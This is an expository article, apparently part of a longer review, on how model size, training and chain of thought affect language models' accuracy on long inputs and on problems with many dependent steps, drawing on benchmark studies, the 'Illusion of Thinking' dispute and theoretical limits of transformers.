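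For OpenAI's next flagship, *GPT-6 Astra* reports MRCR scores of 100.0 percent at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3 percent at 512,000 to a million. Astra loses less than 4 points, while Sol lost almost 18, but Astra's decline in log-odds is the steepest of any model in this section. The log-odds of exactly 100 percent are infinite. If the true score was 99.95 percent, the lowest that rounds to 100.0, the log-odds fell from 7.6 to 3.3, a loss of 4.3, compared with 1.3 for Sol. This doesn't show that Astra copes worse with length, because a handful of failures near 100 percent changes the log-odds enormously. Log-odds are therefore useful only for scores well away from 0 and 100 percent.

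Newer cheap models may have narrowed the gap, but overall scores can't show whether they have done so on long inputs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* says the model nearly matches Astra on coding, computer use and professional work at a fifth of the price. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* placed the next version, GPT-6.2 Sol, level with GPT-6 Astra on an index of general ability, at about 15 percent of the cost per task. However, Luna and the flagship Sol were only 2 points apart on science questions but 50 points apart on the long-context test MRCR.

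### Open models of known size

Price is a poor substitute for a parameter count, which is public for open models. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) is the largest comparison of such models on long inputs, with 35 models tested on fictional documents. A program generated the documents from a database, so the right answers were known in advance and no model had to judge the responses. Some questions ask for a fact from one document, some require combining several documents, and some ask about things the documents don't mention, where the right response is to say so. Each test ran eight times at each of four settings for the randomness of the output, and the scores below are for the best setting at each length.

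Of the 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, all but one lost accuracy. The median loss was 10.4 points, and losses ranged from 3.2 points for GLM 4.7 to 28.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows three families with models of different sizes. GLM 4.5 Air is the smaller version of GLM 4.5.

| Model | Score at 32K | Score at 128K | Points lost | Log-odds lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1 | 44.2 | 10.0 | 0.40 |
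| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.8 | 42.1 | 27.7 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 84.8 | 58.3 | 26.5 | 1.38 |
| Qwen3 4B | 79.4 | 59.6 | 19.8 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 78.0 | 69.9 | 8.1 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 90.2 | 79.9 | 10.3 | 0.84 |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 92.5 | 72.0 | 20.5 | 1.56 |
| GLM 4.5 | 97.4 | 87.4 | 10.0 | 1.68 |

The two larger Llama models decline far more than the smallest, in both points and log-odds. The 70B model starts 16 points ahead of the 8B and ends 2 points behind it. The 405B model starts 5 points ahead of Qwen3 4B, which has about one percent as many parameters, and ends a point behind it. In the GLM family, the smaller model loses twice as many points, but the larger one loses slightly more in log-odds.

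In the Qwen3 family, the link between size and decline depends on whether size means total parameters or parameters used for each token. The two counts differ for 30B-A3B and 235B-A22B, which are mixture-of-experts models and use only 3 billion of 30 billion and 22 billion of 235 billion parameters for each token. The Qwen3 model in the table with the fewest total parameters has the steepest decline, but the one that uses the fewest per token, 30B-A3B, has the gentlest. Roig suggests that the mixture-of-experts design may help models keep their accuracy on long inputs. However, Qwen3 Coder 30B-A3B, a programming model with the same design and parameter counts, lost 20.8 points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, while the general version lost 12.5, a difference that must come from training.

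Training also matters a great deal before the input gets very long. Roig tested the original Qwen3 4B and a later update at 32,000 tokens. Both have the same number of parameters, but the original scored 55 percent and the update scored 79 percent.

The overall scores reflect both how well a model reads and how often it invents answers. Roig's averages imply that each of the three kinds of question contributes about a third of the overall score, so the questions with no answer in the documents can be excluded. On the remaining questions, accuracy fell from about 51 to 32 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, from 81 to 41 for the 70B and from 90 to 53 for the 405B. The two larger models still lost about twice as many points as the smallest, but the 70B remained better than the 8B at finding and combining facts at 128,000 tokens. It falls behind the 8B overall because it invents an answer to 57 percent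 of the unanswerable questions, compared with 32 percent for the 8B.

The larger Llama models lose more partly because they start with higher scores. Across all 26 models, those that scored above 88 percent at 32,000 tokens lost 9.5 points on average, those between 66 and 87 percent lost 18.0, and those below 55 percent lost 7.9. This is roughly what we would expect if length made the questions harder by a similar amount for every model. Models near the top can still answer most questions when they get harder, and models near the bottom already fail most of the questions that extra length would otherwise make them fail. Starting scores can't explain all of the Llama results, though, because the larger models also lose more in log-odds.

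How models rank also depends on which lengths are tested. GLM 4.6 fell only from 93 to 86 percent between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, but dropped to 38 percent at 200,000, where it invented answers to 72 percent of the unanswerable questions. GLM 4.7 had the smallest loss of all at 128,000 tokens, then lost another 26 points by 200,000. Both would have ranked among the steadiest models if testing had stopped at 128,000 tokens.

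Longer inputs in this study also contain more documents, so a question that asks for a total or a comparison may require more facts. For example, as the input grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B's score fell from 93 to 82 percent on questions about one document, but from 93 to 61 percent on questions that combine several. The losses therefore reflect the number of items as well as the number of tokens.

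### The same questions with more text

Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, tested GPT‑4.1 and GPT‑4.1 mini on the same questions with increasing amounts of irrelevant text. They took 200 questions from each of two standard collections and paired each question with a passage of up to 256 tokens that contains the answer. They then added unrelated passages before it until the input reached 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. Only exact answers counted as correct.

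In the first collection, SQuAD, each question can be answered from one passage. Between the shortest and longest inputs, GPT‑4.1 fell from 63.5 to 57.0 percent and mini from 54.5 to 52.0. In the second, HotpotQA, each question requires combining facts from several passages. GPT‑4.1 fell from 57.5 to 30.5 percent and mini from 50.5 to 26.0. The larger model was more accurate at every length, but it lost at least as many percentage points as the smaller one when text was added.

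The paper's text says mini loses slightly more on HotpotQA, but its figures show a loss of 27.0 points for GPT‑4.1 and 24.5 for mini. With 200 questions, chance can easily move a score by 3 or 4 points, so the difference is weak evidence that either model loses more. A single 256-token passage may also leave out some of the information a HotpotQA question needs, in which case the models were partly guessing from the start. And 2,048 tokens is too short to reveal a penalty for small models that appears only in book-length inputs.

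Adding text can also help if some of it is relevant. *RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on software projects, where the code that explains a result may be spread over several files. The researchers hid the expected result in one of a project's tests and asked the model to work it out. A search program supplied other files from the project, up to 10,000 or 30,000 tokens. The 30,000-token version was more likely to include the relevant code, but it also contained more irrelevant code.

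Three Qwen2.5 models had 14 billion parameters each but different training, and they responded to the same added text in opposite ways. With the longer input, the general model improved from 36.0 to 40.3 percent and a version trained on the output of a reasoning model improved from 34.1 to 36.7, while a version trained for programming fell from 40.4 to 37.8. Two much larger models hardly changed. Qwen3-235B rose from 50.7 to 51.9 percent, and DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, went from 58.5 to 58.3. The changes are small, but when Wang and colleagues rewrote the tests with new values, each of the three 14B models changed in the same direction as before.

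In a second task, the models received about 20,000 tokens of files and had to name the ones that a given test runs. When half of the material was irrelevant, empty or unreadable answers made up 77 percent of the general 14B model's failures and 94 percent of the programming model's, compared with 3 to 16 percent for the larger models. Wang and colleagues conclude that scale determines whether a model can still follow instructions when the input is noisy. The third 14B model's result counts against this conclusion. Its F1 score was 0.38, about twice the scores of the other two (0.19 and 0.18) and close to the range of the larger models (0.40 to 0.51).

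Few comparisons vary model size while holding training constant. The clearest is Hsieh and colleagues' comparison of the Yi models, in which the 34-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 6-billion one at 4,000 tokens and also declined less as the input grew. This is direct evidence that size itself can help a model handle longer inputs, but it comes from one family of 2024 models. The Llama 3.1 results point the other way, although the developer may not have trained all three Llama models equally well for long inputs.

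### Scores too low to fall

Some of the smallest models have flat scores because they fail at every length. *LooGLE v2* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on real documents of 16,000 to 2 million tokens, including court rulings, company reports, records of video games and program code. The 1,934 questions require connecting facts from different parts of the text. GPT‑4.1 did best, with 59.2 percent, but its accuracy dropped noticeably beyond 128,000 tokens. Open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored low at every length, and the best of them averaged 29 percent.

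In two of the game tasks, each question has one right option and three wrong ones, so random choice would score about 25 percent. Llama-3.1-8B scored 18 and 19 percent on these tasks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 25 and 24, and GPT-4.1 scored 43 and 40. The two smaller models did no better than chance, so only GPT-4.1's scores had room to fall, which researchers call a floor effect.

The small models made some use of the documents. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 24 percent with up to 128,000 tokens, but 16 percent when He and colleagues cut out the middle of each text to leave 16,000 tokens. On one task, calculating financial figures with a given formula, Qwen2.5-7B scored 84 percent, close to GPT‑4.1's 90. But that task is a small part of the test, and the tasks differ in their typical length, so an average over all of them can't show whether a model gets worse on any one task as the input grows.

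More parameters raised the scores only a little. Llama 3.1 went from 24 percent with 8 billion parameters to 29 percent with 70 billion, and Qwen2.5 went from 29 percent with 7 billion to 34 percent with 72 billion. The Qwen comparison isn't quite fair to the larger model, which had to answer some questions without text that the smaller one received. The 7B version had a context window of a million tokens and the 72B version had one of 128,000, and He and colleagues removed the middle of any document that didn't fit.

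*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) found the same effect in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The paper tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The Llama model's accuracy was already near chance on the shorter inputs, while most of the other models started higher and fell as the inputs grew.

A floor can even make a decline look like an improvement. In Roig's study, only the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, scored better on longer inputs, rising from 24.8 to 28.6 percent. Replying "the documents don't say" to every question would have scored about 33 percent, because a third of the questions have no answer. Llama 3.2 1B's score rose because it invented answers to fewer of those questions, 47 percent at 32,000 tokens and 28 percent at 128,000. On the questions that do have an answer, its accuracy fell from about 10 percent to 7. That drop of 3 points is about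 a third of its initial accuracy, much the same share as Llama 3.1 8B lost.

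## How the number of dependent steps makes a problem exceed a model

Some small models score near chance on long-input tests at every length, so length can't be the only reason they fail. Even a very short problem can be too hard for a model if solving it takes many steps and each one builds on the last.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle can be described in a few lines. A stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, stands on the first of three pegs. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023 moves, and whether each move is legal depends on where the earlier moves left the disks. Finding one subscriber in a telephone directory of 100,000 tokens takes only one step, even though the directory is about a thousand times as long as the puzzle's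 description.

Judging 200 film reviews also takes many steps, but those steps are independent. In the Tower of Hanoi, a disk on the wrong peg usually makes later moves illegal.

Theorists have proved that a model of a given size cannot do some computations in a single pass. A problem can also be too hard for a model that can do each step individually but is unlikely to do all of them correctly.

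### How errors compound

As with the count of film reviews, suppose that a single mistake spoils the result and that errors are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability p then gets n steps right with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ = 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the number of steps at which success falls to one half:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Steps until success falls to half | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
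|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 69 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A test of 100 single steps would hardly distinguish a model that gets 99% of steps right from one that gets 99.9% right. The first makes one mistake on average and the second usually makes none, yet the second can solve problems ten times as long. When p, the probability of getting a step right, is close to 1, ln(p) is roughly −(1 − p), so the number of steps a model can complete correctly half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate. Halving the error rate doubles that number.

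*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to question whether progress in AI is slowing. A model needs 84 percent accuracy per step to complete four steps correctly half the time, 92 percent for eight steps, 96 percent for 16 and 98 percent for 32. Each doubling in length requires a smaller gain in accuracy, so scores on short tests can level off while models keep solving longer problems. By the same arithmetic, a small model that is only slightly behind a large one on short questions may be far behind it on long problems.

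The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for illustration, and their experiments show that the first two are false.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The test by Sinha and colleagues requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, all without a chain of thought.

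Every model except the two smallest was almost perfect on the first turn, but the larger ones kept the total right for many more turns. This is good evidence that size helps with long problems even when each step is easy, although each family had only three or four sizes and the developers may not have trained them all the same way.

Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. At a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50 percent until turn 69. A 50 percent chance at turn 15 corresponds to a constant accuracy of about 95.5 percent, well below the model's accuracy on the first turn, so its accuracy must have dropped in later turns. Sinha and colleagues confirmed the drop by checking each addition separately, whether or not the total was already wrong.

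Accuracy might drop because the conversation gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and controlled how many of them were wrong. When all the earlier answers were right, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which is an effect of length. The drop was smaller for larger models, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect.

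The more wrong answers Sinha and colleagues put in, the further accuracy at turn 100 fell. This happened in larger models too. They suggest that the cause is training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, because after a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation. So a long run can fail sooner than you would expect from its early steps, and a larger model helps with only part of the problem.

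When Qwen3 models wrote a chain of thought before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Deleting the earlier turns also helped the models that answered directly. *LEAD* (2026) extends this approach by testing separate calls that each contain only the current state of a puzzle.

In a final test, the models received many words at once and had to return the sum. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not reliably add more than six numbers. With a chain of thought, Gemini 2.5 Pro could sum up to 120 words correctly at least 80 percent of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet up to 432 and GPT-5 up to 2,176. If the compounding formula held, Gemini would make about one mistake in 540 steps and GPT-5 one in 9,800. The real rates may differ, since a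 model can correct a mistake in its chain of thought. A sum is an easy case of a long problem because a model can add the numbers in separate groups.

### How steeply accuracy falls

A running total repeats one simple step. *GSM-∞* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested more varied arithmetic with a program that writes school word problems of any length. The program first builds a network of quantities, each depending on others, and then turns it into sentences about, for example, animals in zoos, so the number of operations the answer requires is known exactly.

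The results also test the compounding formula. If errors were independent, accuracy would take about 3.3 times as many operations to fall to 10 percent as to fall to 50 percent, since ln(0.1)/ln(0.5) ≈ 3.3. The table compares this prediction with the results on the hardest of three problem sets, without any irrelevant text.

| Model | Operations at which accuracy drops below 50% | Predicted for 10% | Observed for 10% |
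|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 20 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 50 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 | 23 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21 | 70 | 40 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12 | 40 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 60 | 30 |
| o3-mini | 70 | 233 | 110 |

With about ten times as many parameters, the larger Qwen model handles 21 operations to the smaller one's seven, and the larger Llama model handles two and a half times as many as the smaller Llama. According to the formula, the Qwen models' accuracies per operation are about 97 and 91 percent, so a difference of six points per operation is enough to triple the number of operations a model can handle. Training can matter even more. DeepSeek-V3 dropped below 50 percent accuracy at 24 operations, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, did so at 100.

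Every model in the table falls to 10 percent accuracy sooner than predicted, most of them much sooner. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, staying high at first, dropping quickly and then leveling off near zero. If errors were independent, accuracy would fall fastest at the start.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation for this shape. They suggest that a model's attention is always slightly off and that these small deviations add up over a long task. The output stays correct until the accumulated deviation is large enough to make a wrong token more likely than the right one. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, r for the amount of noise and q for the number of ways in which the output can plausibly go wrong. If q is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c is

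1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

The next table sets both formulas so that success is 50 percent at 100 steps.

| Steps | Independent errors | Accumulating deviations (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

If deviations accumulate like this, a model may look flawless on 25-step problems and fail half of the 100-step problems, so testing it only on the shorter ones would not reveal the weakness.

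Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing lists and multiplying long numbers, with three models and 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well, while a formula that assumed independent errors did not. It did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, perhaps because the model uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt prescribed one method, the formula fitted again. But a version in which the deviations grow more slowly with length fits about as well, so the results support gradual accumulation more strongly than they support any exact formula for it.

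The length of the problems a model can handle also depends on how it writes them down. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn numbers into polynomials before multiplying them, which labels each digit with its place. Flash then multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

Irrelevant text lowers the number of steps a model can manage. Zhou and colleagues lengthened problems to 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000 tokens by adding quantities that depend on the relevant ones but don't affect the answer. They scored each model by the area under its curve of accuracy against the number of operations. For the four Llama and Qwen models in the table, scores were 58 to 70 percent lower at 8,000 tokens than without the added text.

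When the context then grew from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 7B lost another 21 percent of its remaining score and the 72B model lost 39 percent. In the Llama family, the smaller model lost more, 40 percent compared with 26 percent for the larger one. Large models scored clearly higher at every length, but as in the question-answering tests, they didn't consistently lose a smaller share of their score.

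### Depth and length in logic problems

The best evidence for newer models comes from the ProloNg benchmark in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026). Each problem consists of rules and facts in the programming language Prolog and a statement, and the model has to say whether the statement follows from them.

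In an everyday version, an employee may use a computer system if she is approved and trained. Approval requires verification, which requires a background check, which requires a confirmed identity. Getting from the question to the confirmed identity takes four rules, so this problem has depth 4. The program makes a statement unprovable by changing one of the facts that the statement relies on. Half the statements are provable, so guessing scores 50 percent.

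The benchmark has 200 questions at each even depth from 0 to 22. Depth is the length of the longest chain of rules. The total work grows much faster than depth because most rules have more than one condition. A typical problem has 268 facts and 2,500 tokens at depth 10, and about 6,400 facts and 62,000 tokens at depth 22. The proof depends on every fact. An ordinary Prolog program solves the largest problems in about half a second.

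All eight reasoning models did almost perfectly on shallow problems, but most were close to chance beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best, with high accuracy to depth 16 and 67 percent at depth 20, about a third of the way from chance to a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5 to depth 12, dropped sharply between 14 and 16, and was near chance at 22. An abstract of the same work, *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, makes the stronger claim that every model falls to chance as depth grows.

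Many of the models failed by answering "unprovable" more and more often. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements. It also rejected 91 of the unprovable ones, but only 11 percent of those answers correctly named the missing fact. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable statements at this depth but named the missing fact for only 34 of them. Accuracy on the unprovable statements therefore overstates how well the models followed the proofs.

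The output token limit explains some of the failures. The two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 27 billion parameters, often used all 82,000 of their tokens before giving an answer, even at depth 10. But GPT-5.5, Claude and DeepSeek used fewer than 20,000 of their 64,000 tokens on average, so the limit did not cause their failures. Al-Negheimish and colleagues say a higher limit might still raise accuracy on the deepest problems.

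In the main benchmark, problem depth and length increase together so closely that the results can't show which one matters. Al-Negheimish and colleagues therefore wrote 50 programs of about 2,600 tokens and asked questions of every depth from 0 to 10 about each. The table gives the average accuracy of four open models on these questions, next to their results in the main benchmark.

| Depth | Tokens in main benchmark | Accuracy in main benchmark | Accuracy with about 2,600 tokens |
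|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 197 | 99.1% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 351 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 6 | 690 | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 1,329 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

With the length fixed, accuracy falls by 17 points between depth 0 and depth 10, which agrees with the results on the coin piles. At depth 0, where the model only has to look up a fact, accuracy is also 14 points lower on the longer programs. Length is only part of the cause of this second drop, because most of the program is irrelevant to a shallow question, and the irrelevant rules look just like the relevant ones.

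Performance only partly tracked model size in this experiment. Qwen3.5-4B was the weakest of the four models and Qwen3.5-27B the strongest, ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token. But on the main benchmark, which includes much deeper problems, DeepSeek outperformed all three Qwen models.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Researchers disagree about whether failures on long problems show that models can't reason. The best-known exchange began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple. It tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that can be made gradually larger. The puzzles included the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's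 agent unless their own agent is there too.

On each puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. In River Crossing, the models failed at three pairs, which take only 11 moves. Near the size where accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current reasoning models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

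Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the tests were at fault. Listing the moves takes about ten tokens per move, so the Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 disks would not fit within the limit of 64,000 tokens. Some outputs broke off with a remark that the pattern continues. The River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution, because the boat held only three people and a boat that size can take at most five pairs across (*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, 2025). When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, the models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

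The objection about River Crossing is right, and a revised version of the Apple paper leaves out those puzzles and all Towers of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. But the main finding doesn't depend on them. Lawsen notes that most models failed before nine disks, far below the token limit. He suggests that they cut their answers short unnecessarily, but this can't fully explain the failures, because the moves they did list included illegal ones. In the eight-disk puzzle, the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255.

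The successful programs show that the models know the method, but not that they could carry it out themselves. The method is a standard exercise and probably common in their training data. When asked for a program, a model writes a few lines of text instead of 32,767 dependent moves, and a computer generates the moves. Asking for a program is the sensible choice for someone who only needs the solution.

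A constant error rate per move, compounded over more moves, explains much of the sudden collapse in accuracy as disks are added to the Tower of Hanoi. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, which roughly squares the success rate if errors are independent. A model that succeeds 90 percent of the time would fall to about 81 percent with one more disk, then to 66, 43, 18 and 3 percent with the next four.

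Sinha and colleagues attribute the results to accumulating errors in execution, the carrying out of a known plan. Raju and Netrapalli tested this by giving models an explicit rule for each move and asking for only the first part of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi solution. Accuracy fell along the curve their formula predicts. Accumulating errors would cause models to fail even when they have the method, a result the Apple paper presents as a surprising limit on reasoning.

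However, accumulated errors don't explain everything. If the error rate were constant and the typical first mistake came at move 40, about four in ten of the 31-move solutions to the five-disk puzzle would contain a mistake. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost every time, so its error rate must be higher in larger puzzles, even early on. Shojaee and colleagues also report that Claude got through more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with 12.

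Compounding errors explain River Crossing even less well, since Claude failed within a few moves on a puzzle that takes 11. Each step is harder than in the Tower of Hanoi, where a simple rule gives the next move, because the solver has to choose among several boatloads and check both banks. Shojaee and colleagues add that the models may have seen few larger River Crossing puzzles in training. The number of steps is therefore a good predictor of failure within one puzzle but a poor one across different puzzles.

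The Apple team also reran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness in its output switched off, and the collapse remained. At eight disks, the model had solved 18 percent of the puzzles with randomness on, and it solved fewer with randomness off. This rules out random word choice as the main cause, but not deviations that accumulate inside the model, since those occur with or without randomness.

Newer models can solve harder puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, each at five or more difficulty levels. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80 percent of all the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70 percent, both ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both newer models also remained reliable on River Crossing at levels where most of the others failed.

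No model did best on every puzzle. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to level 6, while the others mostly failed from level 3, but it failed the Tower of Hanoi at level 4, which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved. Nearly all the models failed at Sudoku from the first level. Utsho and colleagues report results by level instead of by number of moves, so we can't tell how much longer a solution the newer models can manage. Their checking program also rejected any answer in the wrong format, so some of the failures may only be formatting errors.

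## What theory says a model of a given size cannot compute

Theorists study whether any choice of parameter values would let a network of a given size do a computation. If none would, better training can't help. This is a separate problem from compounding errors, which can make a model fail a long puzzle even if it can do each step. Theorists have proved several limits on what a network of a given size can compute, but small models usually fail on problems far smaller than the ones these theorems rule out.

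### Three meanings of capacity

"Capacity" can mean how many facts a model's parameters hold, how much information can move through the network while it reads a text once, or how many operations the network can do one after another.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured storage in *How much do language models memorize?* by training GPT-style models on random data, which a model can only memorize because it contains no patterns. They estimate that such models store about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters could store 3.6 gigabytes. The figure depends on the set-up, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for memorizing random labels.

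We can infer little from this about how the same model handles a list in its prompt. A list that gives each of 10,000 people one of 10,000 possible code numbers contains about 133,000 bits. Eight billion parameters could hold more than 200,000 such lists if the model had memorized them in training. But the parameters stay fixed while the model reads a new list, so that capacity doesn't help. Attention has to carry the information from the list to the position where the model produces its answer, and it can carry only a limited amount.

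A network's depth limits how many operations it can do in sequence, because each layer needs the output of the layer before it. Two networks with equal parameter counts might store similar amounts, but one with many narrow layers can do more operations in sequence than one with a few wide layers.

### Two lookups in one layer

In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) studied how much information attention can carry, using function composition as the task. Here that means looking something up and then using the result to look up something else. The prompt lists everyone's mother ("the mother of John is Helen") and everyone's profession ("Helen is a doctor"), then asks for the profession of John's mother. They proved that a single attention layer can't do this reliably once the lists are long enough.

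The proof replaces the layer with three people. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has to answer the question. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message, but they can't talk to each other. Grace knows the question is about John, so she can send "Helen". Faye may know this too, but without Grace's list she can't tell whose profession Xavier needs, so her message has to cover everybody.

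With n people and n possible professions, there are nⁿ possible lists of professions. Faye needs a different message for each list, which takes log₂(nⁿ) = n log₂ n bits. With four people there are 256 possible lists, so she needs 8 bits. If she can send only 7 bits, she has 128 messages, and at least two lists must share one. Those two lists disagree about somebody's profession, and if that person is John's mother, Xavier can't know the answer.

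In an attention layer, Faye's message corresponds to everything that the list of professions contributes at the position of the query. Each attention head computes a weighted average over the whole text. The professions' share of that average consists of d numbers for the content and one more for the total weight. With H heads and p bits per number, the whole message is H(d+1)p bits long, so the layer must sometimes fail if

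H(d+1)p < n log₂ n.

The theorem calls d the embedding dimension, which normally means the length of the full list of numbers that represents a token. But the paper's definitions and proof use d for the length of a single head's output, which is much shorter.

A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads of dimension 128 and typically runs with 16-bit numbers, so the left side is 32 × 129 × 16 = 66,048 bits. With 10,000 people, the right side is about 132,900 bits, leaving a shortfall R of about 66,800. The theorem also gives a minimum error rate for random lists:

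R / (3n log₂ n) ≈ 17 percent.

For a layer of this width, the limit begins at about 5,300 people. At seven tokens per sentence, the two lists would take about 75,000 tokens, which fits easily into a current context window. A layer with twice as many heads could avoid the limit up to almost 10,000 people, so a wider model has an advantage here.

A real layer would probably do worse than this minimum because, as Peng and colleagues point out, the proof lets Faye encode her list in any way she likes, while an attention head can only output a weighted average. But real lists are seldom random. If the 10,000 people have only 16 equally common professions, each entry takes 4 bits and the whole list takes 40,000, and the theorem no longer rules out a perfect answer.

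More importantly, the proof covers only one-layer networks. A two-layer network can first bring "Helen" to the position of the query and then look up her profession, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. Peng and colleagues say their proof does not hold for multiple layers, though they suspect deeper networks have the same weakness.

### Limits for deeper networks

In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) extended the argument to any fixed number of layers, L. Their task is a chain of L lookups, each of which needs the result of the one before. The lists appear in reverse order of use, followed by the query, so the network must encode each list before it reaches the text that determines which entry matters.

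They proved that a network with L layers fails at this task for some inputs whenever

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where n is now the length of the prompt. If the number of layers stays fixed, the network's width or numerical precision must therefore grow as a power of the input length. But a network with L + 1 layers can solve the same task while remaining very narrow. Adding one layer can thus achieve what would otherwise take an enormous increase in width. The proof doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, unlike earlier limits for networks with several layers.

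However, the exponent is so small that the formula does not apply to real models. It is 1/16 for one layer and 1/256 for two. The Llama layer above has an Hdp of 65,536, or 2¹⁶. At that width, the inequality holds only for prompts of at least 2²⁵⁶ tokens with one layer and 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens with two, whereas a context window of one million tokens is about 2²⁰.

Other theorems compare transformers with electronic circuits. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) explains that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, provided that the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input is. Each stage may contain many gates working at the same time, including gates that take a majority vote.

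Peng and colleagues used a related argument to identify problems that a transformer probably can't solve in one pass once the prompt is long enough. One is deciding whether you can get from one node of a graph to another by following arrows. Another involves rules of the form "if A and B, then C", as in Prolog. These results assume that certain classes of problems differ, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. They also don't give the length at which failure must begin, so we can't use them to predict whether a particular model will fail at depth 10 or 10,000.

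### Why a chain of thought changes the limit

All these limits apply to a single pass through the network. Each token a model writes carries a result from the last layer to the first layer of the next pass, so a model that writes 1,000 tokens can make 1,000 passes in sequence. In the example with John, a model that has written "John's mother is Helen" needs only one more lookup.

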